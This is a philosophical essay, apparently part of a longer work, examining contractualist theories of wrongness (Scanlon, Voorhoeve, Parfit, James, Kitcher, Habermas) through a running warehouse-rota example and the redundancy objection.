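Total well-being is 480 units higher with short notice than with long notice. Moving to long notice would give A 40 more units, but B would lose 20 and the customers would lose 500 between them. The Complaint Model nevertheless supports long notice, because A's complaint against short notice is almost three times as strong as the strongest complaint against long notice.

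This result doesn't depend on the square root. A has the most to lose, and she would be worse off with short notice than anyone would be with long notice. Her complaint will therefore be the strongest on any formula that gives more weight to larger losses and to people who would be worse off. The number of customers doesn't matter either. With a million of them, the sum would favour short notice by nearly five million units, but A would still have the strongest complaint.

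Scanlon does not endorse the model, and Alm reports two of his reservations. First, people can have grounds for complaint that have nothing to do with well-being, as the worker on the night shift does. Second, a complaint usually takes some entitlements for granted. When we ask how much people owe to those in need, we assume that the givers own what they might give away, although the rules of ownership need a justification too. Similarly, A can't reject the one-day rule on the ground that she would be better off if she owned the warehouse. Alm still uses the model, with a broader notion of what is bad for a person, because he finds it hard to apply contractualism at all precisely without it.

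### Should one strong complaint defeat many weak ones?

Under the model, A did not have to suffer for the sake of many small conveniences. Voorhoeve describes a case in which the same protection seems perverse. Nine hundred people, whom he names One to Nine Hundred, live on the coast of a circular island and have a disease that steadily worsens until treated. A rescuer at the centre has to drive to the coast, then go round it clockwise, treating one person a day. If she takes the Alpha road, she reaches One on day 1 and Nine Hundred on day 900. If she takes the Omega road, she reaches Nine Hundred on day 2, One on day 3, and so on until she treats Eight Hundred Ninety-Nine on day 901.

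Nine Hundred waits 898 days longer if the rescuer takes Alpha. Everyone else waits only 2 days longer if she takes Omega. Voorhoeve stipulates that each day's decline matters equally, so Nine Hundred has by far the strongest complaint and the model selects Omega. But the waits run from 1 to 900 days with Alpha and from 2 to 901 days with Omega, so the wait at every place in the queue is a day longer with Omega. Voorhoeve thinks it is clearly a mistake to accept this so that one particular person can move from the back to the front.

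He considers two repairs. The first, from the philosopher David Brink, would let many smaller complaints outweigh a larger one if they are close enough to it in size. That doesn't help here, because Nine Hundred's complaint is 449 times as large as anyone else's. The second is to add up all the complaints and choose the option with the smallest total. This gives the right answer on the island, but it reduces the model to prioritarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being while giving extra weight to the worse off. Each person's complaint is the value of her best option minus the value of the option chosen. Since the best values stay the same whatever we choose, minimising the sum of complaints is the same as maximising the sum of values. In the warehouse, it would take only eight customers to outweigh A.

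One might still sympathise with Nine Hundred, and Voorhoeve lets him argue his side in a closer case. Here another road, Psi, reaches him on day 1 and everyone else a day later than Alpha would, so the two queues now contain the same places. Nine Hundred says that the rescuer could spare him years of suffering by making each of the others wait one more day. People Voorhoeve consulted disagreed about this case, and he is unsure himself. He leans towards treating the roads as equally good, because only luck puts Nine Hundred at one end of the queue or the other, and being lucky doesn't entitle anyone to go first.

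Voorhoeve supports this by changing the case slightly, so that One's disease progresses twice as fast after the first day. Favouring Nine Hundred then makes one place in the queue worse and no place better, and he thinks nobody can demand that. His judgement follows Anonymous Pareto, the principle that one distribution is better than another if, after reshuffling who gets which level, somebody is better off and nobody is worse off.

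Frances Kamm rejects Anonymous Pareto because it leaves out what each person stands to lose. In her example, Ann and Bob are drowning far apart, and a rescuer can save only one of them. If she goes to Bob, she can also pick up Charlize, who could swim ashore but would catch a cold. Anonymous Pareto seems to require saving Bob, since that also prevents a cold. Kamm would toss a coin, because a cold is too trivial to decide between two lives. Voorhoeve answers that if an equal chance of survival is a benefit, then tossing a coin improves the worst position, and the principle permits it. This defends the principle against Kamm's example, but a contractualist can reply that the chance matters to Ann because her life is at stake, which is the kind of fact Kamm says the principle leaves out.

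Parfit uses medical cases to argue against the Individualist Restriction. Jack and some other people are 25 and have conditions that will shorten their lives. In one case, Jack will die at 30 without treatment and the others at 70. Doctors can give Jack 40 more years or each of the others 5 more. Parfit agrees that they should probably treat Jack even if there are twenty others, but not that they should do so no matter how many others there are. In another case, everyone will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can enable Jack to live to 70 while the others die at 30, or they can enable everyone to live to 35. Under the Individualist Restriction, they must give Jack his 40 years even if a million others would each have gained 5. Parfit calls this "clearly false" and thinks the doctors should choose the shared treatment even if there are only about seven others.

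Parfit thinks utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits are distributed, not by adding them up. We favour Jack in the first case because he would otherwise die much younger than the others, a reason that disappears when everyone would die at 30. Parfit would let people appeal to the benefits their whole group would receive, and would give people stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are. The Complaint Model already gives some weight to how badly off people are, but not enough to avoid the problem. If we measure complaints by differences in the square roots of years lived, Jack's complaint against living to 35 instead of 70 is about 2.45, while each of the others has a complaint of only about 0.44 against dying at 30 instead of 35.

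Some contractualists accept the conclusion about Jack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they can dismiss Parfit's intuitions as those of a consequentialist, or keep the restriction because they see no other way to escape utilitarianism's extreme demands. The first reply is weak, since one needn't be a consequentialist to think that a million people matter here. The second is stronger, because if each person may complain on behalf of a group, the complaints of a large enough audience could outweigh Jones's, unless something else prevents it. Parfit relies on priority for the worse off to prevent it, but that only makes Jones's pain count for more, and it is unclear why a larger audience could not still outweigh it.

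### Scanlon's change of mind

Scanlon now says that his original formulation has serious problems, including its "strictly bilateral" comparison, which weighs a person's reason for rejecting a principle against only the strongest reason on the other side. The problem is clearest when the losses are equal. Suppose a rescuer can save either five strangers on one rock or one stranger on another, and whoever is left will drown. All six have the same objection to being left. The one-against-one comparison ends in a tie, and some philosophers conclude that the rescuer should toss a coin.

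Scanlon used to break such ties by imagining a complaint from a member of the larger group. If two people are on one rock and one is on another, either of the two can complain that a principle permitting the rescuer to save the one treats his own presence as making no difference. Michael Otsuka objected that this does not give either of them, taken alone, a sufficient personal reason to reject the principle. Scanlon now agrees, and thinks the complaint was really about the method of comparison, which failed to take everyone's reasons into account, as contractualism requires.

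His new argument keeps the idea that only an individual can reject a principle. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are on one rock, and A, B and C are on another. W wants to reject a principle that would permit the rescuer to save the smaller group. He has to consider that rejecting it would lead to the deaths of A, B and C. But it would also save X, Y and Z, whose reasons counterbalance those of the other three. No reason remains to counterbalance W's own reason to live, so he can reasonably reject the principle. X, Y and Z can each reject it by the same argument. If the rescuer saves the smaller group, she therefore wrongs each of the four.

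As a result, reasons against rejecting a principle add up but reasons for rejecting it do not, an asymmetry that Scanlon admits may be surprising. He compares W to a father deciding whether to stay at work when his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice. Both wishes are reasons for him to go home, so they add up in his decision even though they come from different people. Other people's reasons likewise add up among the things W has to consider, but they never become his personal grounds for objecting.

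When the losses are unequal, Scanlon needs a way to determine how many smaller losses counterbalance a larger one. He knows of no satisfactory general answer, and notes that other theories need one too. He also says that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. Football fans' enjoyment is relevant when the station schedules maintenance, but not when Jones is in agony, even if the station promised its viewers an uninterrupted match. Scanlon concedes that relevance is, broadly speaking, a moral question, and that this weakens a theory meant to explain wrongness by people's reasons. The concession also gives some support to critics who call reasonable rejection redundant.

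Scanlon does not discuss the island, but his revised view can avoid Voorhoeve's objection if a delay of two days is relevant. Suppose One wants to reject a principle that permits the rescuer to take Omega. The 898 days that Nine Hundred would lose with Alpha count against rejecting it. But 898 other people would each lose 2 days with Omega, a total of 1,796 days. If a day's decline counts equally whoever suffers it, their reasons more than counterbalance Nine Hundred's, and One's own 2 days are then enough reason to reject the principle. Similar reasoning could favour the million people over Jack.

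The revision also makes the warehouse case harder, because the manager now has to know what each customer's 5 units stand for. A's having more to lose than any single customer no longer settles the matter. If the units stand for a parcel that arrives a day late, perhaps they are no more relevant to whether A can see a doctor than the football was to Jones. If they stand for a late delivery of medicine, they probably are relevant, and a hundred such deliveries might make it unreasonable for A to reject the one-day rule.

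Scanlon's reply to another of Parfit's cases shows how much can depend on the general effects of a principle. Grey could give an organ to White, losing a few years of life and giving White many more. If we compare only those years, White seems able to reject any principle that lets Grey keep the organ. Scanlon answers that if people had to surrender organs to whoever would benefit more, White could keep his new organ only until someone else would benefit even more from it. This weakens White's reason for wanting people to have to surrender their organs, and everyone has reason to want secure possession of their own body. Scanlon therefore thinks White lacks sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets Grey keep the organ, though he allows that this may be disputed. He also admits that it seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ but much less obvious how the reasons balance, which will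 worry anyone who hopes to explain wrongness by reasonable rejection.

### What actual complaints can tell us

Signing a petition can't make a rule fail Scanlon's test, but the manager can't apply the test without knowing people's reasons, and he needed a source for the figure of 20 for A. If he guesses, he may do no better than Condorcet did when he imagined what freed slaves would do.

Besides burdens, the petition may reveal an alternative he had overlooked, such as fixing four days a week in advance and leaving one open. That can change the size of A's complaint, because her loss depends on what else was possible. The petition may also reveal an objection that his figures leave out, for instance that the workers resent having to treat every evening as the firm's until four o'clock.

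The number of signatures matters too. One worker's difficulty might be peculiar to her, but if forty workers independently describe the same difficulty, it is more likely that anyone in their position would have it, and so more likely that the reason is generic. This doesn't make A's reason any stronger. On Scanlon's revised view, the number can also count against the manager. To reject a principle requiring a week's notice, he has to consider the reasons of all forty workers who would benefit from it, and those reasons add up.

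An actual complaint is better evidence that someone has a reason to object than that the reason is sufficient. Whether the reason is sufficient also depends on how much the alternatives would burden everyone else, and neither the workers nor the manager has heard from the customers.

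## Theories on which actual demands or actual deliberation settle what is wrong

Scanlon's test concerns the reasons people have, so an act can fail it even if nobody has objected. Other philosophers give a larger role to what people actually want and say. William James held that one person's demand is enough to create an obligation. Philip Kitcher and Jürgen Habermas appeal instead to discussion among the people a rule affects.

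### James on claims and obligations

James starts with a universe that contains only physical and chemical facts, and thinks it would make no sense to call one state of it better than another. In his view, if the universe contains a single sentient being, whatever that being feels to be good is good. He can't be mistaken, because there is no standard outside him. If there is also a second being who is indifferent to the first, the same thing may be good for one and bad for the other, and nothing makes either opinion more correct.

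When two people's demands conflict, philosophers want to say that one of them ought to give way. James thinks this "ought" can only come from what some real being wants, because he holds that nothing is good or bad apart from minds. He therefore rejects the common view that a moral order above both parties makes some claims valid and others not, and he compares this supposed validity to the influence of the Pole on a compass needle. He concludes that an obligation exists only where some actual person makes a claim, and that every such claim creates some obligation. On his view, even God's demands would bind us only because God in fact made them.

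James defends the second half of this conclusion by challenging readers to take the slightest demand of the weakest creature and prove that nobody ought to satisfy it. He thinks the only possible proof would be another creature's demand for the opposite. On his view, if a warehouse worker wants the rota in green ink and nobody else minds, the manager ought to use green ink.

This may be right about ink, but it doesn't follow from the first half. Obligations might depend on minds even if not every demand creates an obligation, just as promises depend on speakers although most of what speakers say isn't a promise. *Strenuous Moral Living*, an article on James's ethics, reads him as analysing the conditions under which moral terms make sense. Such an analysis could be correct without settling which demands we ought to satisfy.

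Ruth Anna Putnam, in *William James and Moral Objectivity*, objects that James moves too easily from desires to demands and from demands to obligations. Someone who takes no interest in other people may want rain, but nobody is obliged to supply it. She suggests that James should say this desire is not a claim, because the person doesn't address it to anyone. The worker who wants longer notice but has told nobody would then have no claim either. But James himself writes that a desire "makes itself valid by the fact that it exists at all", which would give the worker a claim.

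### What James does when demands conflict

The manager can't satisfy everybody, so on James's view he should satisfy as many demands as he can. James holds that the essence of good is to satisfy demand. He thinks the capacity to bring happiness is the best of the other candidates for what all good things have in common, but people want many things without aiming at happiness. He also describes the best act as the one that leaves "the least sum of dissatisfactions".

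These two versions of the rule can give different results. Suppose that 40 workers want a week's notice, while the manager and 100 customers want to keep short notice. Short notice would leave each worker with 5 units of dissatisfaction, and long notice would leave the manager with 10 and each customer with 1. If we count demands, short notice wins by 101 to 40. If we add up dissatisfaction, long notice wins, because it produces only 10 + 100 × 1 = 110 units, while short notice produces 40 × 5 = 200. James says that a desire binds us in proportion to its amount, which favours adding up dissatisfaction. He would be happiest if the manager could invent a rota that satisfied both sides.

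James doesn't expect anyone to calculate this in advance. He presumes in favor of existing customs because they have already survived a long contest between people's demands. But every system of rules burdens somebody, and he allows people to try out new ones. He says we should judge these experiments by how much outcry or appeasement follows. He thinks slavery and judicial torture ended in this way, through complaints that people actually made.

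A complaint therefore has two functions in his theory. The workers' demand creates some obligation to give them longer notice, whatever anyone else wants. But whether the one-day rule is wrong on balance depends on the total, and the petition is only evidence of that total. James says that a philosopher who misjudges it will soon learn of the mistake from "the cries of the wounded". This explains how he could write in one essay as though complaints both created ethical truths and were evidence of them.

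James imagines that millions of people could be permanently happy if one lost soul, far away, led a life of lonely torture. He expects us to find it hideous to accept such a bargain. Yet if we add up demands, as his rule does, it seems we should accept the bargain when enough people would benefit, much as a utilitarian would leave Jones in the transmitter room if the audience were large enough. James could count our revulsion among the demands, but then the bargain would become acceptable as soon as people stopped minding it.

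If there is no obligation without an actual claim, James's rule also binds us only if someone actually wants us to satisfy the largest possible set of compatible demands. Boone (2013), in *Taking God Seriously, but Not Too Seriously*, argues that only God could know which set this is, and so only God could want it. If there is no such God, or not yet, the highest obligation in James's theory doesn't exist. Boone adds that God would want this set because it reconciles the most demands. On his reading, God's wanting it makes a possible obligation actual but doesn't explain why it outranks the others. That would be a mixed answer to Socrates' question of whether the gods' love is what makes something holy. It also means that demands alone don't settle what we ought to do, because the importance of reconciling them comes from somewhere else.

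Some readers think this reading makes James too much of a theorist. Syndicate's *Ethics and Philosophical Critique in William James*, a symposium on a book by Sarin Marchetti, presents Marchetti's view that James was a moral philosopher without a moral theory.

### Demands that nobody has a right to make

A mugger demands your phone. According to James, the demand creates an obligation to hand it over, though your wish to keep the phone may outweigh that obligation. Most people would say you never had an obligation, because the mugger had no right to make the demand.

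Feinberg's *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970) describes an imaginary place, Nowheresville, that helps to show what James leaves out. Its people are kind and have duties, but they have no rights. When others treat them badly, they may use force or trickery to get what they want, but they never claim it as their due. They would have plenty of demands in James's sense, but they lack the idea that somebody else owes them what they demand, as a debtor owes a creditor but a victim does not owe a mugger.

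Putnam defends James by pointing out that we can reject a demand as outrageous and still live a moral life. But we may not treat someone as the kind of being that can't make demands at all, which is how racists treat other people. This is an attractive account of respect, but it doesn't imply that every demand creates an obligation, since you can recognise the mugger as a person, listen to him, and conclude that you owe him nothing.

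James's view has a worse implication if many people make the same illegitimate demand. One mugger's wish for your phone may be weaker than your wish to keep it, but forty muggers who would share the proceeds might together want it more. By Boone's account, an obligation that we rightly override still binds us, so we neglect a duty whatever we do. Those who freed the slaves would then have failed in a duty to the slaveholders, who demanded to keep their slaves. James accepts that every improvement leaves somebody's ideals worse off, but it is much harder to accept that the slaveholders were owed anything.

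Some people also demand that others stop making demands. *A Reply to Aikin and Talisse* responds to two critics who accuse James of overlooking this, and argues that his pluralism doesn't oblige him to accept the intolerant. His preference for inclusive arrangements counts against a manager who wants to silence the petitioners, since silencing them would frustrate many demands to satisfy one. But if a large majority wanted to silence a few, James would need a reason to discount the majority's demand, and the mere existence of their demand can't provide one.

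### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Kitcher calls his method democratic contractualism. As with James, the process begins when somebody objects, but the objection only raises a problem for discussion. *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (Kellogg 2022), a review of the book in which Kitcher sets out the method, lists its eleven principles. The first is that a situation is problematic on its face if some people resent that accepted morality permits it. The workers' resentment of the one-day rule and the mugger's resentment of the rule against theft both meet this condition.

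The next step is to ask whether the problem is urgent. It is urgent if participants in a well-informed discussion, all initially sympathetic to the challengers, would endorse it as urgent. In *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, the philosopher Benedict Lane compares this to seconding a motion at a meeting. If there are too many urgent problems to deal with at once, the choice among them is justified as long as the participants would not unanimously rank a neglected problem above a chosen one. The mugger's complaint presumably fails at this stage.

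If the one-day rule passes, people propose responses, assess them and try them out. They might adopt the rota with four fixed days, then check after three months how many workers have lost a childminder and how many parcels have arrived late. The inquiry can end when everyone the new rota might affect would endorse it. But for Kitcher, a change is progressive only if people would keep it through an indefinitely long series of further inquiries, each properly conducted. The staff could therefore be justified in adopting the rota now and find out years later that it wasn't progress.

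Lane states three conditions on the conversation:

- Everyone whom the decision might affect takes part.
- They all have the best available factual information.
- They regard one another with sympathy and as equals.

Because everyone must endorse the result, each participant has a veto. Scanlon prevents people from misusing such a veto by asking whether their rejection would be reasonable. Kitcher relies instead on participants being informed and sympathetic. A customer who wants her parcel on Tuesday is supposed to withdraw her objection once she understands and cares about the burden that Tuesday delivery puts on the worker.

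The first condition is hard to meet, and accounts of it differ. Kellogg's list requires only that the discussion represent all stakeholders' perspectives, so it can include people who can't attend. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports that Kitcher wants discussions of global warming to represent future generations, and that he regards the French Citizens' Convention on Climate as a good start. But future people can't correct anyone who misrepresents them, so these discussions would depend on guesses about what they would say.

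Kitcher's method also depends less on actual discussion than it first appears to. It begins when somebody actually resents the one-day rule, though it also provides for periodic reviews when nobody complains. From there, most of the principles concern what an ideal conversation *would* endorse. Kitcher insists that his method is for real people, and he allows an individual to work out alone what the relevant group would conclude. The conclusion of a real meeting in the warehouse would then be evidence of what better-informed and more sympathetic people would decide, and it could be wrong.

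### Lane's challenge to a pure procedure

Lane nevertheless reads Kitcher as proposing a pure procedure for moral progress. He defines pure procedural progress as change that counts as progressive solely because of the procedure that produced it. A procedure for justice usually ends, as a trial does, but moral progress could go on indefinitely. Lane's evidence is that Kitcher says justification emerges from the process of inquiry and defines progress by whether justified changes last. Kitcher also denies that moral progress consists in discovering truths that exist independently of us.

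If there is no independent truth to aim at, we need another way to find out which procedure is right. Kitcher proposes that we study clear cases of progress, such as the abolition of slavery, and work out what they had in common. He thinks they roughly approximated the ideal conversation. Lane notes that this is an empirical claim and could be false.

One commentator quoted by Kellogg thinks Kitcher's account of moral progress is false, because much of that progress came when the dominated seized power from the dominant. The suffragists, for example, were not invited to a conversation, though Kitcher regards this as an error that a better method would have corrected. Kellogg finds both accounts too simple, since neither explains how people give up fixed habits and preferences. In his example, the American debate about assisted dying was stuck on whether it was suicide or homicide until a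 court convicted the doctor Jack Kevorkian in 1999, after which people began to consider other aspects of the question. If conflict like this is essential to the clearest cases of progress, studying those cases will not lead us to a method based on conversation among sympathetic equals.

Lane thinks that Kitcher, even if he has the history right, must also explain why moral progress matters. Alphabetising a bookshelf is not moral progress, because it hardly matters, whereas abolishing slavery mattered enormously. Someone who thinks a procedure helps us reach an independent moral goal can say that progress matters because the goal does, but a pure proceduralist has no such goal to appeal to.

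Kitcher's best reply is that the ideal conversation matters because it still meets a need that people will always have. In his account of the origins of ethics, early humans lived in groups but had only limited sympathy for one another, so they kept running into conflict. They invented rules to reduce the conflict, and then also needed a way to solve the new problems the rules caused.

Lane replies that the need is ambiguous. Perhaps our ancestors wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of living with unsympathetic people. In that case, morality is a means to a more comfortable life, and we are mistaken to think that abolishing slavery mattered in itself. Or perhaps they wanted to become more sympathetic for its own sake. But then we need to know why greater sympathy is morally good, and Lane thinks any answer must appeal to a standard outside the procedure. If so, the conversation is only a means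 of meeting that standard, like a trial.

Kitcher can say that moral truth is whatever survives a long series of successful inquiries, so progress doesn't have to be measured against any further standard. Lane thinks this only moves the question, because we can still ask whether that success is moral success. He remains hopeful about pure proceduralism, and suggests that shared projects might create moral facts in something like the way they create money and marriages. This might explain how moral facts could exist without being there to discover. It is less clear how it would explain why they matter, since people can share a project that doesn't matter.

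Lane's dilemma may be too strict, however. A value can give us reason to use a procedure without determining which result is correct. The freedom to risk one's own money is a reason to respect the outcome of a fair bet, but it doesn't determine who ought to win. Similarly, Kitcher might say that a conversation matters because the participants are entitled to an equal say in the rules they live under. The conversation would still settle the length of notice. But Kitcher would have to accept that the conversation does not produce the participants' equal standing. It would be wrong for the manager to shut the night shift out of the meeting, whatever those present decided.

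### Habermas and unequal speakers

In his discourse ethics, Habermas treats moral rightness as what everyone affected would accept in an ideal discourse. He tries to find the rules of a fair discussion in the practice of arguing itself. Jaggar and Tobin (2013) set out his rules in *Situating Moral Justification* before criticising them. Speakers must not contradict themselves or use the same expression in different senses. They must be truthful and give reasons for their views. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any assertion, introduce their own, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may coerce anyone else.

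Habermas thinks that we presuppose these rules whenever we try to convince someone, so we can't consistently reject them while arguing. Suppose the manager announced that he had convinced the staff of the merits of short notice by forbidding the doubters to speak. His announcement would contradict itself, because silencing people isn't a way of convincing them. Lane points out that Habermas derives his rules from the nature of discourse, while Kitcher expects our idea of the best conversation to keep changing as we learn from experience.

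Discourse ethics seems to demand real discussion more firmly than Scanlon does. Habermas denies that a philosopher can validate a moral agreement by a thought experiment, and requires people to discuss it with one another. But he accepts that no real discussion will fully meet his conditions and that a close enough approximation has to do. So if rightness depends on what people would accept under ideal conditions, a real agreement can be mistaken. Jaggar and Tobin present discourse ethics as a theory of how people justify moral claims, and they too compare good moral reasoning to a fallible legal procedure.

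Their main criticism is that when speakers are unequal, these rules favour the more powerful, who have more influence over the agenda, what counts as evidence, and when discussion ends. If the manager opens the meeting by asking how the firm can fill orders at the lowest cost, the workers may all speak but spend the whole meeting answering that question.

Vocabulary can have a similar effect. Habermas restricts moral argument to questions of justice that speakers can put in universal terms, and leaves questions about the good life to particular cultures. Jaggar and Tobin think that a dominant culture's ideas will then pass for universal ones. Many Westerners, for instance, define poverty as a lack of money or goods, whereas some indigenous Australians consider themselves poor if they lack kin. Jaggar and Tobin also cite the philosopher Uma Narayan, who recalls that many girls of her grandmother's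 generation thought they were personally unlucky and didn't trace their misery to social arrangements. A person in that position might need to talk to others like her before she could state her complaint to anyone else, so an open debate among formal equals may be a poor place for her to start.

Listeners can also fail to understand a speaker's perspective. Habermas expects participants to take up one another's perspectives, but Jaggar and Tobin doubt that privileged people can do this merely by imagining themselves in someone else's place. A privileged person may imagine a worse-off person's life as simple and idyllic, or as nothing but misery. Condorcet's fears about freed slaves are an example of this kind of failure.

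A defender of Habermas can answer that these are failures to meet his conditions. Habermas says that real discussions need institutions to counteract inequality, and these could include separate meetings where the night shift works out what it wants to say. Jaggar and Tobin admit that his ideal may allow this, and they share the ideal of discussion without domination. But they think inequality is too common to address only when applying the theory. Their criticism gives good reason to distrust an agreement reached by unequal people, even when everybody had a turn to speak. It is a weaker objection to the claim that rightness depends on an ideal discourse, since the discourse they criticise is not ideal. It is strongest against the view that whatever a real meeting decides is right, because defenders of that view must be able to tell when the participants were equal enough.

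### Consent and refusal

Even philosophers who reject all these theories can agree that an actual objection sometimes makes an act wrong. A dinner guest who stays after her host asks her to leave wrongs him, although she would have done nothing wrong by staying if he had not asked. By contrast, someone standing on your foot ought to get off before you say anything.

Feinberg's account of rights helps explain the host's power. Someone who has a right against another person can insist on it, complain if the other person violates it, or release that person from the duty. A lender can ordinarily forgive a debt, but in Nowheresville the borrower would owe repayment only to God or to a sovereign, so the lender could neither forgive the debt nor complain if the borrower kept the money. *Claims and self-respect*, a set of course notes on Feinberg, describes the people of Nowheresville as lacking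 the power to control others' duties by claiming or waiving them.

This power is compatible with very different theories of wrongness. A utilitarian can defend it by saying that people are usually happier when they control their own homes and bodies. Scanlon can say that everyone has reason to want such control, as he does when he explains why Grey may keep his organ. On both accounts, the host's request changes what the guest may do because a more general principle already gives the host authority over his home, but the request doesn't make that principle correct.

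The authority also has limits, which are missing from James's theory of demands. The host can send his guest home, but his objection can't make it wrong for his neighbours to hold a dinner. A warehouse worker's refusal to lend the firm her car settles whether the firm may use it. Her objection to the one-day rule doesn't settle whether that rule is wrong, because the manager and the customers also have an interest in the rota.

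The absence of an objection is also different from consent. A surgeon who performs an unnecessary operation on an unconscious man wrongs him, even though the man has said nothing, because the surgeon needed permission and didn't have it. The dinner guest already had permission, and the host had to speak to withdraw it.

Consent also raises a difficulty for Kitcher. According to Justice Everywhere, he welcomed using technology for social experiments in moral inquiry, provided all participants gave informed consent. If the same condition applied to a trial of the new rota, one worker could refuse to take part even though an ideal conversation would endorse the trial. Kitcher could reply that her right to refuse comes from the conversation. But then a later conversation could end that right, and if he thinks this would wrong her, he is relying on a standard that doesn't come from the conversation.

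## Whether reasonable rejection explains wrongness or only indicates it

Kitcher seemed to need a moral standard independent of his ideal conversation, and critics suspect that Scanlon needs one independent of reasonable rejection. They think that whatever makes it reasonable to reject a principle has already made the acts it permits wrong. If they are right, a reasonable complaint is only a sign of wrongness, and Scanlon's theory is a variant of the evidential view.

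### The redundancy objection

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised an early version of the objection in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), with the example of torturing babies to death for fun. Thomson, as quoted in Hieronymi's *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, cannot believe that the torture is made wrong by the fact that rules nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Her impression is that "the explanation goes in the opposite direction", and that people would agree to forbid the torture because it is so plainly wrong.

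A contractualist can answer this version by refusing to count "because it is wrong" as a reason for rejecting a principle. But the objection can do without that reason:

1. Torturing someone for fun is wrong because of the agony it causes the victim.
2. The same agony makes it reasonable for the victim to reject any principle that permits the torture.
3. So the agony already explains why the torture is wrong, and the victim's grounds for rejecting the principle add nothing.
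4. So reasonable rejection is at most a sign that an act is wrong.

Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, counts seventeen philosophers who made the objection, or something similar, after Scanlon published his book in 1998. One of them, Simon Blackburn, used the example of principles that lead to vast inequalities of wealth. If such principles are rejectable because of the inequality, it seems simpler to say that the inequality makes them wrong.

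However, the first two claims don't entail the third. The agony might explain the wrongness by giving the victim grounds for rejection, which in turn explain the wrongness. Similarly, a candidate may become mayor because her promise to fix the buses won her votes, and the promise doesn't make the votes redundant. Or the agony might explain the wrongness and the grounds for rejection separately, as an infection may cause both a fever and a rash. The grounds for rejection would then only indicate the wrongness, as the rash only indicates the fever.

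In a footnote replying to Thomson, Scanlon says that reasonable rejection explains wrongness. He agrees that a baby's needless suffering and death make torturing it wrong, but says they do so by making it reasonable to reject any principle that would allow the torture. This position is consistent, but he still has to show that reasonable rejection adds something to the explanation that the suffering and death don't already provide.

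### Stratton-Lake, McNaughton and Rawling

In 2003, Philip Stratton-Lake defended Scanlon with the same-fact reading, on which an act's being wrong just is its being forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. But a critic can still say that the cruelty of torture is reason enough not to torture, and that the fact that such principles forbid it gives no further reason. Stratton-Lake therefore suggested that Scanlon stop treating wrongness as a reason in its own right.

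Scanlon already says something similar about goodness. On his account, to call a holiday good is to say that there are reasons to take it, such as the rest you would get. Its goodness is not a further reason. Philosophers call this a buck-passing account because it passes the role of providing reasons from goodness to other facts.

McNaughton and Rawling reply that passing the buck doesn't help. Suppose that nobody could reasonably reject some principle forbidding torture. If the principle is basic, it gives us sufficient reason not to torture. If other reasons support the principle, those reasons are sufficient. We needn't mention rejection in either case. They conclude that "there is sufficient reason not to reject principles that forbid this" is just a long-winded way of saying "there is sufficient reason not to do this". (Stratton-Lake told them that he wanted Scanlon only to stop treating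 wrongness as a reason, not to adopt a full buck-passing account. They doubt that one can do the first without the second.)

They also show that the theory is easy to misstate. A principle banning pointless whistling permits people to tell the truth, and we could reasonably reject it, but that doesn't make telling the truth wrong. We have to add that the principle is rejectable *because* it permits the act in question. Stratton-Lake considers this formulation in his response, *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy*.

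If the long-winded sentence and the short one meant the same thing, the constitutive view would be empty. They mean the same only if every reason for rejecting a principle is also a reason against each act the principle permits, and Suikkanen argues that some of these reasons aren't. For example, a drunk driver may get home without hurting anyone. Many people would be hurt if drunk driving were permissible, so they have strong reasons to reject a principle that allows it. But those injuries can't be a reason against this particular drive, which injured nobody. Suikkanen says the same about attempted murders that fail.

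A critic can reply that the driver still put people at risk, and that the risk was a reason not to drive. A better example is a week in which the warehouse manager posts the rota late but no worker has any plans, so nobody loses anything. The workers still have reason to reject a principle that lets him do this whenever it is cheaper, because they want to be able to count on their free time. Hieronymi quotes Scanlon making a similar point about privacy. Even if nobody happens to be listening to our phone calls, we also need the assurance that nobody will.

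So the two sentences have different meanings. But a utilitarian who judges general rules by their total effects can also consider the workers' need for assurance. To show that rejection matters, Scanlon has to say something about how we compare people's reasons.

### What the comparison adds

Paletta (2014), in *The Structural Competence of Contractualism*, argues that no single objection to a principle makes an act wrong. In his example, a man sleeps with his best friend's fiancée, and the friend's pain and the man's disloyalty seem enough to explain why this is wrong. If the betrayal would prevent a terrorist attack, there would be just as much pain and disloyalty, but the people who would otherwise die would have a stronger objection to forbidding it than the friend has to permitting it. Paletta adds that even a complete list of the objections wouldn't settle whether the act is wrong,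 because we would still have to judge which are stronger.

A critic can accept this and make the comparison without mentioning rejection. Philip Pettit suspects that contractualists already rely on some independent standard, such as how happy a principle leaves the worst off. Paletta replies that there is no fixed standard, because being reasonable means taking other people's interests into account, and different interests matter in different settings. It may be reasonable to reject a principle that lets a judge favour her family in court, but not one that lets her favour them at home. This is a fair answer to Pettit, but someone who thinks there are many moral considerations and no formula for weighing them could also weigh loyalty against lives case by case, without asking what anyone could reject.

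Scanlon's limits on which reasons count distinguish his theory more clearly. Ridge (2001) answers the redundancy objection by pointing out that, for Scanlon, reasons for rejection must be agent-relative. Such reasons refer to the person who has them, as "it would hurt *me*" does. A poor man can object that inequality lets richer people outbid him for a home, but not that inequality is bad in itself. Blackburn's example therefore leaves out a step that the theory requires. Suikkanen adds that this limit affects which principles can reasonably be rejected, so the theory can't be redundant. But he admits that the wish to avoid redundancy doesn't justify the limit, and Parfit thinks Scanlon should drop it.

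The Complaint Model shows that much can depend on how we compare complaints. Adding them up gives us prioritarianism, which doesn't need to mention complaints, but comparing the strongest ones does not. In the earlier example, the model selected long notice, which left worker A at level 60 and the manager at 70, because A's complaint of 3.27 against short notice was the strongest.

Now suppose the manager could also keep A on call day and night. This would leave her at 4 and him at 144, with the customers at 80, as they are under short notice. The model rules this option out, since A's complaint against it is √60 − √4 ≈ 5.75. But because the manager's best available level is now 144, his complaint against long notice rises to √144 − √70 ≈ 3.63. That is stronger than A's complaint of 3.27 against short notice, which is still the strongest complaint against it. The model now selects short notice,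 even though short and long notice leave everyone as well off as before.

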